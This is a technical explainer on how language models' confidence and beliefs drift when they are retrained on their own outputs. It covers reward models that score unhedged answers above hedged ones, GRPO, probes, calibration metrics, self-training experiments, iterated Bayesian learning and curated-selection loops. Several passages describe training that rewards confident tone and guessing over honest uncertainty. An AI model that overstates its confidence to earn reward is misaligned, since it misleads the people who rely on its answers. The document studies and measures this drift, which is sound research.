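# Belief drift in language models retrained on their own reward-shaped outputs

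## The retraining loop and how a model's beliefs are measured

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Developers train many of these models partly on text that earlier models wrote, which reflects what the earlier training rewarded. This can cause belief drift, a change in what a later model reports as true or in the probability it assigns to a claim being true.

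A model might give 60% probability to 1791 as the year a minor composer died and spread the other 40% over nearby years. When asked for the year, it could answer "probably 1791, but I am not certain" or just "1791". If training gives the unhedged answer a higher score, the model will give such answers more often, and the developer may then collect thousands of them to train a successor. The successor's training data would then state the date as fact, even though nobody has found new evidence for it.

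The harm from this depends on which unhedged answers reach the data. Suppose the first model samples its answers according to its own probabilities, so that 60 in every 100 name 1791 and 40 name other years. A successor that learns those frequencies will no longer express uncertainty in its answers, but it will still give 1791 a probability of 60%. If the scoring also favors the most common answer, nearly all of the answers in the data may name 1791, and a successor that fits the data will give that year a probability close to 100%.

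The cycle is a retraining loop, and it runs like this:

1. The current model generates answers to a batch of questions.
2. A person, a second model or a checking program gives each answer a reward, which is a number.
3. The developer keeps the best-scoring answers, or keeps them all and gives the better ones more weight.
4. The developer trains the next model on the result.
5. The next model generates answers, and the cycle starts again.

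One pass through the loop is called a round. In reinforcement learning, rounds can be very short because the training program adjusts the model after each batch, and the "next model" is the same model, slightly changed. The missing hedge in the composer example is a reward artifact, which is a feature that appears in the outputs because it earned reward, not because the evidence supports it.

Any such loop raises three questions. The first is whether the model's stated belief changed, meaning the answers and confidence it gives. The second is whether its internal belief, or how likely it treats a claim as being true regardless of what it writes, changed too. The third is where the loop ends. It may settle at a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged, where the model's belief in a claim could be an accurate 60% or a baseless 100%.

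### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices and use it to score millions of new answers. Its scores don't necessarily match how people use the answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared reward scores with how often people relied on answers expressing different levels of certainty. People relied on plain statements 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones 10%. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored plain statements highest, at 4.0 on average, compared with 0.8 for emphatic ones and −1.9 for hedged ones.

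A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the output against an answer key or a test suite, usually giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tone doesn't affect the reward, and neither does confidence unless the designer builds it in, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under that rule, the composer answer has an expected score of 0.6, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

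GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a method for turning rewards of either sort into training. The model samples a group of G answers to one question, answer i earns the reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If two of eight answers are right and a program scores them 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

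Now suppose all eight answers name 1791, four flatly and four with a hedge, and a reward model scores the flat ones 4 and the hedged ones −2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the flat answers get an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1. Since every answer names the same year, the training signal depends only on whether an answer hedges.

### Reading a belief from a model

The easiest way to measure a model's belief is to ask how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models for a percentage and, separately, for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. But a stated confidence is itself an output, so training can shape it like any other. It can also be nearly constant. *Large Language Models are overconfident and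 amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems and found confidence mostly above 0.90 for all of them, although their accuracy differed considerably.

Researchers can instead read the probabilities that a model assigns to answer options. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labeled the options with letters and compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that option was right. For open questions they used P(True), in which the model proposes an answer, then sees that answer with the options "True" and "False", and the probability it gives "True" is the measurement. The format of the options affects the results a good deal. Without letters, a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer. When Kadavath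 and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoids the wording problem by considering probabilities over the meanings of answers.

Training on reward makes a model's beliefs harder to measure, whatever the question format. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for the right year and 0 for anything else. A model that is 60% sure the year is 1791 then does best by answering 1791 every time. Training can raise its probability of writing "1791" to 99% even though it still treats the date as only 60% likely to be right. P(True) is less affected because it is measured with a different question, but the same training can change the model's answer to that question too.

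A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) trained a probe on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them correct, and then applied it to the models' own answers. They chose wrong answers that the model could identify as wrong in a separate exchange. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but answer correctly when asked where she was born.

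The probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in this set, but much better at predicting whether the model would later withdraw its answer. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations toward the "incorrect" side, the models withdrew their answers more than 70% of the time. Pushing the other way almost stopped withdrawals. This is good evidence that the models use what the probe detects. The result also calls for caution, because the same model held one "belief" while writing an answer and another when asked about it afterwards. Probes often fail on material unlike their training examples, which a round of retraining may produce, and the measures can disagree after fine-tuning.

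Whether any of these states count as beliefs is disputed. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife but the snow knows nothing about it. Their main worry is that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict it badly. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would therefore not consist of beliefs. They answer that further training can change this, because truth can become part of what the states are for when human feedback rewards truthfulness. On that account, training that rewarded only a confident tone would not give this reason to attribute beliefs to a model. The measurements don't depend on settling the dispute. "Internal belief"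 here means how likely a model treats a claim as being true, as estimated from answer probabilities or activations.

### Calibration, temperature and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right is overconfident by 30 points. Calibration drift is the change from a calibrated starting point, so if an earlier version gave the same answers at 60% confidence, the model has drifted by 30 points.

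Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with varied confidence. It sorts them into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

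Temperature is a single number that sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities, and it also sets how random the model's sampling is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a 90% probability to about 71%, and a temperature of about 5.4 lowers it to 60%.

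With 60% confidence in every answer, the model in the example is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for the four wrong answers as for the six right ones. The model lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25.

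| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The last row has the worst ECE but perfect discrimination. A retraining loop can therefore spoil a model's calibration while preserving the information needed to repair it, and ECE alone does not show whether that information remains.

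### Overconfidence after post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it, typically with instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) followed by RLHF or another use of reward. In an early report on how post-training affects calibration, Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, while the same models after RLHF looked very miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions onto whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

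The same temperature worked each time, which suggests that reward had mostly sharpened the probabilities and left the information in them. But the experiment was quick, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that temperature could not undo. Adjusting the temperature also does not fix how confidently a model words its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models at the maximum temperature still favored emphatic phrases over hedged ones.

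*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models when they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 0.13. The chat template, which marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's, added nearly 0.03 more. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE going from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma 3. These comparisons measure the combined effect of post-training, so they don't show how much of the loss of calibration came from reward.

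It is still unclear which measure is most reliable afterwards. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after a temperature correction. In the 2026 tests, the larger Llama model, in chat format, had an ECE of 0.41 for stated percentages and 0.11 for P(True). The method may explain part of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, so a model that gives high confidence to every option does badly because three of the four are wrong.

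Their most relevant finding for retraining is that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. When the same answer appeared as the model's own reply rather than as part of the user's message, confidence was higher by 16 points on P(True), 18 on stated percentages and 27 on the verbal scale, averaged over the six models. Kadavath and colleagues had remarked in 2022 that models had no explicit way to tell their own text from a third party's, but the chat template provides one. A loop in which a model grades its own outputs would therefore start from inflated grades, although presenting the answers as the user's reduces the inflation without retraining.

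Figures from late 2026 on the leading models measure guessing, which is related to overconfidence but distinct from it. The "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 has a rate of 60% (24 of 40). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

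GPT-6.2 Astra was also second among all models for accuracy on that test, so wide knowledge does not by itself stop a model from guessing. The hallucination rate can also fall quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But a high rate does not prove that a model's internal belief is inflated. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so a model that is correctly 55% sure scores higher on average by answering than by refusing. It will be wrong 45% of the time, and each wrong answer adds to its hallucination rate.

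## Retraining on unrewarded answers

A developer can run a retraining loop without a reward by having a model answer a set of questions, training the next model on every answer, and repeating. This is the control case for belief drift. Any change in confidence comes from the retraining alone, so a loop with a reward must produce a larger change before any drift can be attributed to the reward.

### A five-round experiment

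In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran such a loop on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round, the model gave one short answer to each of 3,000 questions from two public collections of trivia and search queries. They then trained it on its own answers for two passes, and the trained model answered the same questions in the next round. They ran the five-round loop three times from the same starting model, using different random seeds for sampling and training.

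Each version answered 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose, corrected for its general preference for some letters. This measures the model's internal belief rather than its stated confidence.

The starting model was very overconfident, with 57.3% of its answers right and an average confidence of 96.3%. On 283 of the 600 questions its confidence was at least 99.9999%, so it could hardly rise any further. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model first by fitting a temperature on half of the test questions. They applied the same temperature to the final model on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The fitted temperature averaged 10.5. At that temperature, a confidence of 99.9999% on a four-option question becomes about 58% if the other three options are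 equally likely.

After five rounds, accuracy and AUROC had barely changed, going from 0.573 to 0.567 and from 0.711 to 0.704, but confidence had risen. Calibration drift reached +0.049, so a model that started out calibrated would now be overconfident by about five percentage points.

Accuracy also fell at the top of the ranking. Among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, it dropped from 0.867 to 0.800 (from 104 to 96 right answers out of 120). AUROC barely reflects this drop because it weights every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and it fell in all three runs.

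### Why exact samples should change nothing

None of this had to happen. Write p_θ(y) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the answer y. Training on an answer moves the parameters along ∇ log p_θ(y), the direction that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. If the answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution, the average direction is

Σ p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = Σ ∇ p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

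where the sums run over all possible answers. The first step uses the fact that ∇ log p equals ∇p divided by p. The last uses the fact that probabilities always add up to one, whatever the parameters.

Suppose that in the composer example, one adjustable number, the log-odds of 1791, controls the model's 60% belief. Training on the answer "1791" raises that number in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and training on any other answer lowers it in proportion to 0.6. In 100 exact samples, the 60 increases of 0.4 and the 40 decreases of 0.6 each total 24, so they cancel.

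The argument covers only the average step at the current parameters. A finite sample will differ slightly from that average, and after the first step the remaining answers come from a slightly older model. On average, training on those answers moves the new model back toward the old one. The argument therefore rules out steady drift in one direction but allows random change.

The loop in the experiment broke the condition in two ways. The first was truncated sampling. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the sampler kept only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. If the model gives one token 96% and another 4%, such a sampler always picks the first, so retraining on any of the answers raises that token's probability.

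Truncation also sharpens the model, which causes the cutoff to remove more of its distribution in the next round. The most likely token alone passed the 95% mark on 73% of steps at the start and on 90% after five rounds.

The other departure was training on each answer twice. The model gave only one answer per question, so repeated training pulls it toward that answer and away from its original distribution over answers. Suppose a model is split 60 to 40 between two answers on each of 100 questions, and is trained on one sampled answer per question until it has learned them perfectly. It now gives 100% to the favored answer on about 60 questions and 100% to the other answer on about 40. Its average probability for the favored answers is still about 60%, but its confidence is 100% on every question. Two passes have a weaker effect in the same direction.

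To separate the two causes, Sumit and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and 0.69 nats when two options have half each. In the standard loop, the average entropy per token on the model's own answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, equivalent to a drop of 20.5% per round.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
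|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling (standard) | 0.795 | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 0.856 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 0.881 | 3 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 0.944 | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1.003 | 1 |

Repetition caused most of the entropy loss. The half-data version took as many training steps as the single pass but lost twice as much entropy per round, so the amount of training cannot fully explain the loss. Removing both departures from the argument's assumptions kept entropy nearly flat, as expected, going from 0.292 to 0.296 nats.

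In that flat run, however, the model became underconfident by about seven points on the multiple-choice test (calibration drift −0.073), although the entropy of its own answers did not change. This was a single run, but sampling several exact answers per question also produced underconfidence, more with four answers (−0.129) than with two (−0.069). The zero-gradient argument does not explain this, because more samples should represent the model's distribution better. Sumit and colleagues suggest that confidence rises when the model trains on tokens it was already sure of, and falls when training gives more weight to tokens it was unsure of. This explanation fits all of their runs, but they did not test it separately.

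### Remedies and recalibration

Sumit and colleagues also tried methods that others had proposed against overconfidence or the decay of self-trained models. Truncated cross-entropy skips any token to which the model already gives more than 90% probability, and is unrelated to truncated sampling. An entropy bonus adds a term to the training objective that favors spread-out probabilities. Focal loss multiplies each token's weight by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's current probability, so tokens the model is already confident about count for little. The reference-data method replaces half of the model's answers with the correct answers supplied with the questions.

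| Version of the loop, after five rounds | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy of most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.711 | 0.867 |
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Half the answers, two passes | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
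| Two exact answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

No version both kept the model calibrated and clearly improved its ranking, as measured by AUROC. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus each kept drift within two points of zero, but their gains in AUROC could be due to chance. Focal loss and the two-answer version raised AUROC but made the model underconfident. None of the versions changed accuracy much.

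The reference-data result shows why the calibrated starting point matters. From that start, mixing in reference answers left the model underconfident by 19 points, the largest drift in the table. The same mix lowered the uncorrected model's ECE by 0.072, but that model was very overconfident, so anything that reduced its confidence would have lowered its ECE.

Most of the damage was a change of temperature, so refitting the temperature should repair it. This normally requires labeled questions. In each round, Sumit and colleagues instead chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions match that of the calibrated starting model. This method needs labels only once, at the start. In all but one version of the loop, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting with labels. The exception was label smoothing, which trains on blurred targets and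 probably changes the shape of the distribution as well as its temperature.

Recalibration made little difference in the standard loop, where the drift was small. ECE had risen from 0.074 right after the first calibration to 0.090, and it was 0.090 with either the old temperature or the new one. Recalibration helped more where the drift was larger. With focal loss, it lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, and AUROC afterwards was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the recalibrated standard loop. Combining focal loss with recalibration therefore gave better ranking without the underconfidence. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, recalibration cut ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 after training on reference answers alone.

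Another test trained the model only on the half of its answers in which it was more confident. This produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half, and sharpened the model faster. Fu and colleagues (2025) had proved that a related filter prevents self-trained models from degrading, but their filter used a fixed base model to score several candidate answers. Sumit and colleagues offer their result only as a warning, since it comes from one run and one selection rule. Their filter also acts as a reward for confidence, which makes the test more like the loops where a reward selects the data.

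The comparison of remedies used one small model and 600 questions, with confidence read from option letters. The differences are small, each main version was run three times, and the study did not correct for the number of comparisons. Its original hypothesis was that calibration would degrade before accuracy, but accuracy did not degrade in any run. The results are good evidence that repetition and truncation can sharpen a model's beliefs without a reward, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a model many times bigger.

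Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration error rose over rounds of self-improvement. They used the multiple-choice test MMLU to test Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each round of most of their experiments, the model answered, wrote feedback on its answer and revised it, but its weights did not change. They also fine-tuned both models on a dataset of corrections and then ran the same kind of rounds.

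In Huang and colleagues' study, expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth the high-confidence answers were less accurate. This agrees with the retraining experiment, but the cause may differ. Llama 2's accuracy fell as it kept revising, and falling accuracy raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. Fine-tuning also improved Llama 2's calibration and worsened the other model's. The paper is inconsistent about when to recalibrate. Its abstract recommends doing so at every step, but its results show a markedly lower ECE from recalibrating once at the end.

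### Where an unrewarded loop ends

Five rounds of retraining are too few to reveal a fixed point, so most of the evidence on where the loop ends is mathematical. The endpoint depends on how each learner forms a belief from the previous learner's answers.

The simplest learner reads 100 answers to the composer question and adopts the share that name 1791 as its own probability. Starting from 60%, the average change per round is zero, but the share in a sample of 100 typically differs from the previous learner's probability by about five points. The next learner adopts that share, and nothing corrects the error. The probability stops changing only at 0% or 100%, where a learner always gives the same answer. Reaching one of these takes roughly 135 rounds on average, with a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at 0%. Every chain therefore ends in unfounded certainty, even though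 the average probability across many chains stays at 60%.

The same process removes rare material. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and if it is absent, a learner that copies frequencies can never produce it again. This is part of what researchers call model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses rare content, then variety, and eventually ability.

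Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on their own text for three rounds, using a billion tokens per round. When the models wrote this text without a prompt, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger. Both also became worse at predicting their original training text. A round on real text from the models' usual second training stage raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the training settings did not cause the declines. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results are evidence of a slow loss of ability rather than of belief drift.

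#### Bayesian learners return to their prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains of such learners, a set-up known as iterated learning. Each learner sees data d from the one before, draws a hypothesis h with probability P(h | d), and generates new data from h. All learners share the same prior. Griffiths and Kalish wanted to explain how languages change as they pass between generations, but the proof works for any kind of hypothesis.

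They proved that the probability of a learner holding h converges to the prior probability of h. To see why the prior is a fixed point, suppose one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior. Its data then follow P(d), and the next learner's hypothesis has probability

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

summed over all possible data. Another round leaves the distribution as it was. The chain also reaches this point from any start, provided it cannot get permanently stuck in one hypothesis or cycle forever.

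Suppose the learners' prior gives 70% to 1791 and 30% to 1792, and each learner passes on a single report that matches its own view 90% of the time. If the first learner believes the answer is 1792, the second has a 28% chance of believing it is 1791. That chance rises to 65% after five rounds and is within half a point of 70% after ten. If the first learner had instead believed the answer was 1791, the chance would have fallen from 100% toward the same 70%, so the first learner's evidence ends up having almost no effect on what later learners believe.

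Each learner in the chain would be reasoning correctly if its data came from the world. But the data come from another learner and contain less information about the world each round, while every learner applies the prior again. The 70% is a frequency across learners, not any one learner's confidence. A learner that has just read a report giving the date as 1791 assigns that date a probability of 95%.

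If learners instead always adopt the most probable hypothesis, much as a model might always give its top answer, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners. In the example, such learners would believe whatever report they read, and the chain would settle at 50% for each date, erasing the prior's moderate bias. With a stronger prior of 95% for 1791, they would ignore a contrary report and all end up believing in 1791.

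More data per round slows the loss. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a result by Rafferty and colleagues that chains with training sessions of fixed length soon stop learning anything new. The paper counters the prior's influence by changing the length of the sessions as the chain goes on. Even then, the chain keeps only the main hypotheses and loses their original proportions.

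#### Kernel regression shrinks toward zero

Self-distillation means training a model on an earlier copy's outputs. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first mathematical analysis of what repeating it does. They used kernel regression, a method that fits a curve to data while penalizing complicated curves. The training labels split into independent components, and each component k has a number d_k that is large if the method can represent it easily. With a penalty of strength λ, fitting a component of size z means choosing the value a that minimizes

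(a − z)² + (λ / d_k) a²

The solution is a = z × d_k / (d_k + λ), so each fit keeps the fraction d_k / (d_k + λ) of the component. If the next fit uses these predictions as its labels, it multiplies the component by the same fraction again.

With λ = 1, one fit keeps 0.9 of a strong component (d = 9) and 0.5 of a weak one (d = 1). After five fits, the first on true labels and the other four on predictions, 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 of the strong component remains and 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03 of the weak one. Both approach zero as the fits continue.

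In the version that Mobahi and colleagues analyzed, each fit must reach a set training error, so the penalty changes from round to round. The signal then reaches exactly zero after a finite number of rounds. If each fit has zero training error, every round reproduces the same model, much as exact sampling leaves a language model unchanged on average.

Some shrinkage helps because weak components are often mostly noise. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly self-distilled image classifiers, accuracy on new images first rose and then fell, and the models received no new information in either phase.

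Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, asked what happens if each round also uses the true labels. Give the true labels a weight α and the previous predictions a weight 1 − α, and let b be the fraction of a component that survives. At a fixed point,

b = d / (d + λ) × (α + (1 − α) b)

which gives b = d / (d + λ/α). For any α above zero this is more than nothing. The endless loop ends up where a single fit on the true labels would with the penalty raised from λ to λ/α.

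| Fraction remaining, with λ = 1 | Strong component (d = 9) | Weak component (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One fit on true labels | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Five fits, then only predictions as labels | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Five fits, with a quarter of the weight on true labels | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Endless fits, only predictions as labels | 0 | 0 |
| Endless fits, with a quarter of the weight on true labels | 0.69 | 0.20 |

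The true labels keep the model's beliefs from drifting because they reintroduce the original evidence in every round. If they are included only at the start, their effect fades, however many there are.

### How closely language models match these learners

The Bayesian theorem assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. In the experiment on Qwen3, each round continued from the previous round's model, so the starting point changed. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) stayed closer to the theory in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. In each of ten rounds, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages from the round before. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters.

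Guo and colleagues' results look much like convergence to a prior. Llama 2's text lost most of its variety in rare sentence constructions but little in common ones. They also started one chain with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text. Scores for how systematically form follows meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first chain and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. But they sampled with truncation and made three passes over the data, the same departures that sharpened Qwen3, so the similar endpoints may partly reflect the training recipe. They describe the link to Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

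Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4 without retraining it. They showed it ten coin flips, asked it to estimate the coin's chance of heads, generated ten new flips from that estimate and repeated this for 12 rounds. Runs that started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads mostly ended close to 0% or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior about coins, and it resembles what people do in the same task. But a learner that just copied frequencies would also drift to these extremes, in around 14 rounds from an even start. Either way, the estimates became extreme although nothing rewarded extreme estimates.

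Kernel regression is less similar to the language-model loops. The main reason to expect its results to carry over is that very wide neural networks can behave like it. But kernel regression fits each round from scratch and passes on full numerical predictions, while the language-model loops pass on sampled text. It also predicts that signals fade, whereas Qwen3 became more confident in the standard loop.

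The anchoring result only partly holds here. Mixing in reference answers kept Qwen3's most confident answers accurate, but the model's confidence became less well calibrated than in the loop without reference answers. Anchoring keeps a model close to the added data, and a list of correct answers contains no information about how uncertain the model should be.

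## Retraining on outputs selected by a reward

In an unrewarded loop, answers become more or less common from one round to the next largely by chance. A reward favors the same outputs every time, so its effects add up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out where such a loop leads. Its main example is image generators. Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each prompt, the user enlarges a favorite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model that trains on this dataset learns the users' taste, although it never sees a score or a rejected picture.

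### The selection model

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model in round t produces output x, and let r(x) be the reward for that output. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces K independent outputs, x_1 to x_K.
2. A person or program picks one of them, choosing x_k with probability e^{r(x_k)} / (e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}).
3. The developer trains the next model on a large number of such picks.

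The rule in step 2 allows for noisy choices. An output whose reward is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than a rival's is twice as likely to win. With K = 2, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to fit a reward model to human comparisons.

If the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, its probabilities are

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × E[ K e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})}) ]

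where the average E runs over K − 1 rivals from the same model. The factor K is there because x could be any of the K candidates. The multiplier can never exceed K, so a small K limits how much one round can change.

As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the average of e^r over the model's outputs. The two Ks cancel, which leaves

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^{r(x)} / E_t[e^r]

The denominator is the same for every output, so p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) e^{r(x)}. Each further round multiplies by e^{r(x)} again, and after t rounds

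p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) e^{t r(x)}

RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The optimal distribution is proportional to p_0(x) e^{r(x)/β}, which matches the loop's formula when β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of picking and retraining are therefore equivalent to one run of RLHF with β = 1/t. A developer who runs RLHF chooses β once, but in the loop it falls from 1 after the first round to 0.1 after the tenth and keeps falling with each further round.

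### A reward for saying "certain"

Suppose a model includes the word "certain" in 20% of its answers to a question, and raters are twice as likely to pick an answer with the word as one without it. The odds of "certain" start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With a large K, each round doubles them, so after five rounds they reach 8 to 1, which means 89% of the model's answers include the word. After ten rounds, 99.6% do, even though the model has received no new evidence about the question.

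The share grows more slowly when raters have fewer answers to choose from. After five rounds, it is 55% if they choose between two answers and 76% if they choose among four, as Midjourney's users do. In every case, the share still ends at 100%.

A reward for tone can also change which answer the model gives. In the composer example, the raters have no preference about the year, and 60% of the answers name 1791 at the start. If "certain" is equally common whichever year the model names, that share stays at 60% in every round. Suppose instead that the word appears in 30% of the answers that name 1791 and in 5% of the rest, which is still 20% overall. The share naming 1791 then rises to 86% after five rounds and approaches 90%, because 18 of every 20 "certain" answers named that year at the start.

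Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar side effect in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round their model generated 50,000 pictures, and they used the selection rule to keep 2,500. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label. This reward didn't favor any class directly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When the reward was the probability of "airplane", the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

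### Where the loop ends

The selection step needs differences in reward to work on. With a large K, the average of e^r rises in each round by its variance divided by its current average. In the "certain" example, e^r is 2 for a fifth of the answers and 1 for the others, so the average is 1.2 and the variance 0.16. The average rises by 0.13, to 1.33. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues proved a lower bound on the rise:

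E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t(e^r) / e^{r*}

Here r* is the highest reward the starting model's outputs can get. The average reward therefore keeps rising until the variance in reward is zero, and a distribution is a fixed point only if all its outputs have the same reward.

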